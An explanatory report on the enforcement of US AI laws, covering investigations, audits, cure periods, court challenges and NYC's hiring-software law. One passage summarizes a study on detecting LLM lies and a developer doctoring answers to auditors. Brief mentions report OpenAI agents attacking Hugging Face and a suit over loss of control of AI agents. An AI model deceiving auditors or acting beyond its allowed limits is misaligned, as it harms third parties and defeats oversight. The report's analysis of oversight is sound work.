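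Private suits are most useful when a violation injures an identifiable person who can find out what happened. They are a poor way to enforce a duty to publish a data summary or follow a safety plan, since a breach may injure nobody until there is a disaster. Enforcing those duties before then requires someone with the power to investigate the company.

### Demanding documents

People who sue a company can demand its records only after filing a case, and often only after a judge has refused to dismiss it. Officials can usually demand records earlier. In Texas, a consumer complaint allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The office can ask about an AI system's purpose, the kind of data used to train it, how the company measures its performance, and its known limitations. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before suing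 it.

Investigators can't obtain records that a company never kept, so some rules require companies to keep them. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. From January 2027, Colorado health insurers that review treatment requests with AI will have to keep audit logs and records of how they manage their models.

A company under investigation normally pays to find and hand over documents, and the state pays for their review. Some laws shift part of the state's cost to the violator. New Jersey's attorney general can recover the costs of investigating a business that uses an undisclosed bot. California's privacy agency can recover its reasonable investigation expenses from data brokers that fail to register.

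Documents are limited evidence because the company usually wrote them. They can show what its managers knew and what tests they ran, but an investigator has to test the model to learn how it behaves now.

### Testing a system directly

Neither the Forum nor Orrick mentions a power for officials to test a private company's AI system under any of the 28 laws. A Maryland law that is not on the chart comes close. It requires health insurers to let the state's insurance commissioner inspect any AI system they use to help decide whether treatment is necessary. This was probably easier to enact for insurers than it would be for AI developers, because insurance commissioners already examine insurers' books. In the European Union, the Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models.

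Officials don't need special powers to test a product that anyone can use. An investigator can open an account, pose as a troubled teenager and see whether the chatbot offers a crisis line. SB 942 makes another test easier by requiring AI providers to offer a tool that detects content their systems generated. But officials can't run these tests on a model that a company uses only internally, and the tests don't show how a public model produced its answer.

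Direct testing costs the regulator more than reading documents because it requires engineers and computing power. Taxpayers pay for both unless the legislature lets the regulator bill the company, as insurance regulators commonly do when they examine insurers.

### Requiring an independent audit

Legislatures can avoid much of that public expense by making companies hire outside auditors. Of the 28 laws, only New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, appears to require this.

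An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required chatbot operators to have a third party audit their compliance and to publish a free summary of the results, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no audit requirement. SB 1119 added one a year later. From July 2027, operators must have an independent auditor examine child safety, send a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days and post a public summary within 90. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers.

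The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. This saves public money, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Two other California laws from 2026 address the quality of auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from selling audits that state law requires. SB 813 lets the state designate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The only sanctions Orrick lists are removal from the registry and loss of the designation. Those could end an auditor's business in California, but only if the state notices poor work. The registry law takes effect in January 2029, 18 months after the chatbot audit rule.

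### What auditors need

A legal right to an audit may achieve little if the auditor can't see enough of the system. Companies resist giving outsiders access to a model's internal workings because this could expose trade secrets or personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much that access matters and whether more data or computing power can replace it.

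The researchers simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. Access ranged from seeing only a model's final answer to seeing its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and answer. Data was the number of questions or transcripts available to the auditor, and computing power was the size of the probe.

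For one task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between the groups runs from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average answers, and the auditor can already see the answers.

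Access mattered much more when the simulated developer cheated. In this task, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe's score is how often it would rank a random fake above a random honest response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw numerical output added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layers together added about 0.11 more. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

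The last task was to detect lies by four large language models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for a lack of access. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, below the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

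Those lie-detection scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, where the model was instructed to deceive. A probe with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on those lies but 0.67 on other kinds. More data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned quirks of its training examples. An auditor who passes a model using such a detector has therefore shown little about whether the model tells other kinds of lies.

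The results suggest that a law should match the auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. An audit for bias may need thousands of queries but no access to trade secrets. An auditor checking whether a company might doctor its answers needs to see inside the model. Orrick's summaries of the new audit requirements in California and Illinois don't mention any minimum level of access.

The exact figures are a weak guide for legislators, though. The models in the bias and cheating tasks were tiny, with five input features each, and the examples of lying came from a benchmark. The study measured computing power by the size of the probe, so it doesn't show how large a budget an auditor would need.

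Real investigators may get less access than the simulated ones did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, which the evaluation group METR published in August 2026. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report. If an audit law sets no minimum for access or data, an auditor would have to negotiate both with the company paying for the audit.

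## How do safe harbors, cure periods, delays and court challenges weaken penalties?

At least five of the 28 laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart contain a cure period (time to fix a violation after notice) or a safe harbor. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as keeping certain records. Penalties also may not apply if legislators postpone a law or a judge blocks it.

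| Law | Provision | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | 60-day cure period; defense for self-discovered violations | Fix and document the violation, or find it in one of several listed ways |
| Utah HB 452 | Defense for suppliers of mental health chatbots | Keep documentation and write a detailed safety policy |
| Utah SB 149, as amended by SB 226 | Safe harbor for disclosure | Tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI |
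| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | Protection for good-faith removals | Remove reported images in good faith |
| Colorado SB 205 | Defense in the 2024 act; 60-day cure period in the 2026 rewrite | Follow a recognized risk framework (2024) or fix the violation (2026) |

Five laws are 18% of those in the chart, or 21% of the 24 that impose a duty. The true number is probably higher. Montana's critical infrastructure law would be a sixth if the count included laws that accept a plan written for federal regulators as compliance. The Minnesota and Connecticut laws are part of general privacy statutes, and most new statutes of that kind allow 30 to 60 days to cure a violation, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States*.

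### Sixty days to fix a violation in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Suppose a landlord's tenant-screening software has a rule written to reject applicants with disabilities. A rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website, and the office investigates.

If the attorney general concludes that the landlord broke the law, the office must send a written notice that identifies the provisions at issue. It can't sue until the 60th day after the notice. If the notice goes out on March 1, the landlord has until April 29 to cure the violation, change its internal policies and send a written statement with supporting documents. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* that the policy changes must also guard against violations other than the one in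 the notice.

A landlord that does all this on time pays no fine, because the attorney general can no longer sue over the violation. The law doesn't define "cure," so deleting the rule might be enough, or the landlord might also have to reconsider the people it rejected.

HB 149's fines therefore fall mainly on companies that ignore the notice. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation adds $2,000 to $40,000 a day. If the landlord kept using the rule and a court counted 60 days, a curable violation would cost between $130,000 and about $2.4 million.

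The cure period has few limits. It is open to repeat offenders and to companies that broke the law on purpose, and most of HB 149's prohibitions cover only intentional conduct. A company that breaks the promises in its written statement owes $10,000 to $12,000, the same as for a curable violation it never fixed. State licensing agencies can suspend a violator's license or add a fine of up to $100,000, but only after a finding of a violation, and a company that cures in time avoids that finding.

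### Defenses for companies that find their own violations

HB 149 also protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, outside feedback or state agency guidelines. An internal review counts too, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, a set of voluntary steps for finding and reducing AI risks. The law names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Without this defense, companies would have a reason to avoid testing, because any violations they found could be used as evidence against them.

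The wording of this defense may protect more companies than legislators intended. The enacted text doesn't explicitly require a company to fix the violation, and it mentions a recognized framework only in connection with internal reviews. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, describes the defense as one for companies that cure a violation and follow such a framework. Feedback can come from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred," so a company could argue that an angry email from a customer is enough. A court might well reject that argument, because many cases begin with a complaint and the defense would then cover most defendants.

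### Utah's protections for documentation and disclosure

Utah's HB 452 regulates mental health chatbots and, among other things, bans suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. A supplier has an affirmative defense if it keeps proper documentation and has a detailed policy setting out its main safeguards. An affirmative defense is a set of facts that defeats a claim, and the defendant normally has to prove them. The state can still bring a case, and a supplier that starts writing its policy after a complaint arrives probably can't use the defense.

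The documents can also help the state, because investigators would otherwise have to work out for themselves what safeguards a chatbot has. But a policy can read well and do little for users, so the defense works as intended only if the state is willing to compare the policy with the product.

Utah's SB 226 has a simpler safe harbor. The bill narrowed the state's 2024 AI law so that businesses must disclose their use of generative AI only in "high-risk" interactions, where the system collects sensitive personal information and is involved in a significant decision, such as a medical or financial one. A business may not know in advance which conversations will qualify, but under the safe harbor it doesn't need to, as long as it clearly tells users that they are dealing with AI. Consumers then get the disclosure even in some conversations where the law doesn't require it. The state gives up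 very little, since it had no reason to fine a business that always discloses its use of AI.

### Good-faith removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since May 2026, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has given online platforms 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images published without consent. Its safe harbor protects a platform from claims over removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but it doesn't excuse violations such as ignoring a valid request.

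This gives platforms a reason to remove an image when in doubt. Victims benefit, but so does anyone who files a false complaint to get a lawful picture taken down. The person who posted the picture can't hold the platform liable for removing it in good faith.

### Cheap compliance or a free first violation?

A notice costs the state much less than a lawsuit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the 2026 rewrite of the state's AI act, gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first fiscal year. Legislators assumed the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That budget is enough to send notices but not to bring many lawsuits against large companies.

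Cure periods also suit honest mistakes. Many AI laws use terms that no court has interpreted, so a company can break the law without realizing it. If it fixes the problem within 60 days, its users are probably better off than if it had spent two years in court and then paid a fine to the state.

But a company that knows it can fix a violation without penalty after being caught has less reason to comply before then. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year, the penalty is $2 million, and the state has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching a violator. Without a cure period, the expected penalty is $200,000 a year, so complying is cheaper. With one, the expected penalty is zero as long as the company can fix the violation in time. Its cheapest plan is to wait for a notice, which would take about ten years to arrive on average. Waiting that long would save the company about $1 million.

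Legal fees and bad publicity would make waiting less attractive than this example suggests. The result also depends on the low chance of detection. If anyone can spot the violation, such as a missing notice on a website, the company will get the letter quickly and save little by waiting. Cure periods work less well for hidden violations, such as a biased scoring rule, and for irreversible harm. Adding a missing suicide protocol to a chatbot, for example, doesn't help a user who has already died.

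Colorado's rewrite has a 60-day cure period, which expires at the start of 2030 and has tighter limits than the one in Texas. The attorney general doesn't have to offer it for knowing or repeated violations, or where a cure seems impossible. Each January, beginning in 2028, the attorney general must also report how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to fix the violation in time. These figures would show how often private warnings work, but the reporting requirement expires with the cure period, so the law guarantees only two reports.

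The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. To give businesses more time, the Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. Failing that, it wanted the rules to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they were systemic or uncorrected. Under that definition, a company that deliberately broke the law once might still be able to cure the violation and pay nothing. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged the state to strengthen the rules instead.

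### How Colorado delayed and then replaced its AI act

Colorado's original act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and was due to take effect in February 2026. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and carry out annual impact assessments. Companies could defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognized framework such as NIST's.

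Technology companies complained that the act would be costly and hold back innovation. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, and legislators postponed the act to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions. A working group that Polis set up delivered a draft in March 2026. But StateScoop reported in late April that nobody had introduced a bill based on it, with only a few weeks left in the session.

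By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to block the act, and the Justice Department had backed the suit, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department said Colorado was forcing companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected racial groups or the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Backing the suit was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

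Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. An April 27 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, under the act or any replacement law, to request an injunction. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime. The company faces no penalty or investigation for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction request.

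Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the AI's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

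SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed the original act. The new law doesn't postpone the original act's start date, so under a literal reading the original act applied for the second half of 2026. In practice it seems to have had no effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented."

xAI can still challenge the new law. Weiser must adopt the main rules by January 1, so a request for an injunction could come that month. It may be harder to win, because the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination, the Justice Department's main target, is gone.

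Postponing a bad law can give legislators time to fix it, but it also encourages companies to put off preparing. A company that spent 2025 preparing impact assessments for Colorado did work that the state no longer requires. California moved the start of SB 942, its AI labeling law, from January to August 2026, and the European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act.

### First Amendment challenges

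xAI's other lawsuit has so far failed to stop AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The company argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest. California says the summaries are factual information about a product, so an easier test applies.

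Judge Jesus Bernal largely agreed with the state and refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional question open.

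California's defense of AB 2013 against xAI's challenge could make the law harder to enforce. The state's lawyers told the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. If the state later sues a developer over a vague summary, the developer can cite the argument about high-level descriptions in its defense. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, but the state seems to intend to enforce it. California's Justice Department asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

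A judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes the first time they were challenged in court. AB 2839 restricted distributing deceptive, digitally altered election material in the months before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued in September 2024. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later, before that year's presidential election, and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

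Courts treat these laws differently because the laws regulate different things. AB 2013 makes companies describe their own products, which the First Amendment allows more readily than a ban on political content. A ban like AB 2839 can cover satire as well as fraud. Most of the laws on the Forum's chart require disclosures or safety measures, so the deepfake rulings are a limited threat to them. The risk is greater for laws that restrict what an AI system may output.

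### The executive order against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and he criticized Colorado's act in particular. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration still needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress.

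The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado came four months later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that again singled out Colorado's 2024 act, although the state had already replaced it. Other states were not obviously deterred. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning.

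Federal pressure may have more effect on enforcement than on legislation. In his June 2025 signing statement for Texas's HB 149, Governor Greg Abbott said that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct executive agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. Congress has passed no such law, and the instruction might not bind the attorney general, who is elected separately and is the only official who can sue under HB 149. But a state that could lose more in federal grants than it could collect in fines has a reason not to enforce its AI law, and it doesn't have to announce that decision.

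## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

New York City has seldom enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an outside auditor has tested it for bias. The law names an enforcement agency, allows daily fines and provides no grace period for fixing violations before penalties apply. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society. It is also the best-documented case of an AI law with penalties but little enforcement.

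### Which software the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools," meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. A program that ranks résumés can qualify, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet doesn't. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job tied to one.

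The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined "substantially assist or replace" in the Rules of the City of New York. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a software score and a writing test equal weight can therefore fall outside the law. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had objected that the department's draft defined these tools too narrowly.

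### The audit and the impact ratio

An employer can rely on an audit for only one year and must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The auditor can't work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't keep a list of approved auditors.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

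impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, the software advances 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.979. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and warrants a closer look.

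Auditors must repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. In the same example, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789 compared with white men. The auditor may leave that ratio out because the group makes up less than 2% of the applicants. This exception has a statistical reason, since advancing just one more of these women would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The auditor must still report the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

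An employer whose software gets a bad audit result only has to publish it. In another of the department's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit," and only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could keep using this software under Local Law 144, though the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (DCWP, 2023), warns that other laws against discrimination still apply.

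### Notices and fines

Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that they will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employment section of their website is enough. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless a different law requires it, for example because of a disability.

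The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day that an employer uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate notice. The department's penalty schedule, also in the Rules of the City of New York, sets the usual fines at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 after that. Under that schedule, using one unaudited tool every day for a year could cost an employer about $546,000. Failing to notify 1,000 candidates could add well over $1 million.

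Local Law 144 doesn't give candidates a new right to sue, though it preserves any right they have under other laws.

### A search of 391 employers

The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the department twice delayed implementation while it wrote the rules, and enforcement began on July 5. That autumn, 155 Cornell students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers for the paper *Null Compliance*. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer leading internships.

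The students acted like diligent job seekers. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but they didn't submit applications. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
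| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and most of the documents they flagged as possible audits were something else, such as a diversity report.

The sample leans toward professional jobs, so the percentages may not hold for employers of warehouse workers, for example. The search took place only about four months after enforcement began, and it could not detect notices that employers emailed to applicants.

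### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

The study does not show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law, because outsiders cannot tell why an audit is missing. An employer may not use hiring software at all, or may use it in a way that the department's definition excludes. It may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or has decided to hide a bad result.

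The researchers called this "null compliance." They could count the employers that had complied but not the violators, because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the answer can depend on its internal procedures. If two companies use the same software but only one gives the score more weight than any other factor, only that company needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

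Some employers seem to have kept their audits private. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that threshold. The tools in those audits may have been that fair, but the researchers thought it more likely that employers with poor results were not publishing them. An employer might reasonably fear that a published ratio of 0.6 would help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and prefer to risk a city fine.

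A good published ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair either. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. An audit could miss this discrimination by pooling different jobs, which the department's guidance allows. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the sales job, the software advances 60 white applicants and 30 Black applicants. For the warehouse job, it does the reverse. Overall it advances 90 of 200 people in each group, so the pooled ratio is 1, although the ratio for each job is 0.5.

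The law did change some behavior. One employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using hiring software for New York City jobs but still used it elsewhere.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

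The auditors first tested whether a complaint would reach the department. They called 311, the city's general hotline, with questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls were misdirected. Operators often sent callers to other agencies. They told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

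The auditors then rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had posted bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, possibly including several at the same company. These involved issues such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them and the data they used. The department's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had advised on writing the rules.

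The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because an agency that seldom looks for violations will have little evidence of them. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, track whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

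But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the problems the auditors had found, though it said it might review some of them.

### Four causes of weak enforcement

Relying on complaints probably weakened enforcement the most. The department asks people who complain to name the tool, describe any notice they received and explain the suspected violation. Most candidates would learn about the tool from the notice, so if an employer skips both the audit and the notice, they have little to report, and even a working hotline would help only those who already suspect something.

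The department could have looked for violations itself. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no such power, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office found proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The law's text doesn't forbid it, and the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Federal discrimination cases could also have provided leads, and the auditors used some to look for companies the law might cover.

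The narrow definition makes both complaints and investigations harder. Even a candidate who knows software scored her application can't see how much weight the employer gave the score. An investigator would have to interview managers and read internal records to find out, and an employer could avoid being covered by the law by changing the weights. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and putting all the audits in one public repository. Investigators would then have fewer innocent explanations to rule out when an audit is missing.

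A lack of expertise better explains the poor review of the 32 companies than either of these causes. Those companies had already posted audits, so the department didn't need a complaint to find them or a broader definition to know what to check. In June 2025 the commissioner at the time told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes an "education-first approach" to compliance. More money might have paid for specialists, but using the workbook and calling the technology office would have cost little.

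The low chance of being fined is a bigger problem than the size of the fines, which can add up well beyond the headline figure of $500 because violations accrue daily. If an employer had a 1% chance of paying the maximum for a full year, its expected penalty would be about $5,500, which would hardly persuade it to publish a result that could help applicants sue.

### More staff in 2026

The city has started to address its staff shortage. In December 2025, a month before he became mayor, Zohran Mamdani said that many existing laws were going unenforced and that a lack of funding was a critical reason. He promised to double the department's funding, according to Streetsblog's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025). He chose Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department.

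By May the department had 409 employees and authorization for 561, the most in its history. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given at a budget hearing that month, describes millions of dollars in recoveries from delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and other businesses, but lists no cases under Local Law 144. Levine planned to use the first new positions to begin implementing major new laws, so the extra staff may do little to enforce Local Law 144, which is older and has been neglected.

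In a speech in the fall, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive investigations, helped by a new research and analytics division, and advised them to inventory their hiring tools.

The city has shown less sign of changing Local Law 144 itself. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. To measure compliance, the city would also need to find out which employers use the tools and how much weight they give the scores.

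## Which American AI laws have been used against a company or person?

At least two of the 28 laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, have led to a public case. No company is known to have paid anything under either law. Officials who have acted against large AI companies have mostly used older laws, chiefly those against unfair and deceptive business practices.

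The table sorts the laws by their status in early December 2026. The numbers in parentheses are full months in force.

| Status | Laws | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Used in a public case | Tennessee HB 2091 (29), federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (18; platform duty 6) | 2 |
| In force, no known public case | Utah HB 452 (18), Illinois HB 1806 (16), California SB 243 (11) | 3 |
| In force, record of use unclear | New York City Local Law 144 (41), Utah SB 149 (31), California AB 3030 (23), Montana SB 212 (19), Nevada AB 406 (17), Minnesota HF 4757 (16), Texas SB 1188 (15), Maine LD 1727 (14), New York S 3008C (13), California SB 53, AB 489 and AB 2013 (11), Illinois HB 3773 (11), New Hampshire HB 143 (11), Texas HB 149 (11), Connecticut SB 1295 (5), California SB 942 (4) | 17 |
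| Not yet in force | Colorado SB 205 (as rewritten), New York RAISE Act | 2 |
| No duty on companies | Arkansas HB 1876, California AB 316 and AB 1008, Delaware HJR 7 | 4 |

At least two laws have been used against a company or person. Officials may also have used some of the 17 laws with an unclear record without attracting attention, for example if a licensing board disciplined a single clinic. California's SB 53 is especially hard to classify because the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over its loss of control of AI agents relies partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other statutes.

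If nobody has used any of the 17, then 2 of the 22 laws that are in force and impose a duty (9%) have led to a case. That share doesn't mean much yet, because nine of the other 20 have been in force for less than a year. The oldest, Local Law 144, has been in force for more than three years, and the city's budget testimony in May 2026 listed no cases under it.

The known actions under the two used laws are below.

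| Law | Target | Who acted | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | James Strahler | Federal prosecutors in Ohio | Guilty plea; 15 years in prison for three crimes | No fine reported |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez | Federal prosecutors in New York | Charged; no known verdict | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com | Federal prosecutors in New Jersey; Homeland Security Investigations | Domains seized | None |
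| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 12 "nudify" companies | Federal Trade Commission | Warning letters | None so far |
| ELVIS Act | Coca-Cola | Johnny Cash's estate | No known ruling or settlement | Damages sought |

### Prosecutions for publishing deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries." For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image isn't a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or caused it.

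Strahler, from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone to make more than 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). The Act's criminal ban covers publishing such images, so it applied to Strahler but not to the companies whose tools he used.

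In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Take It Down Act probably accounts for little of that sentence. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and only the charge of publishing digital forgeries came under the Act, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026).

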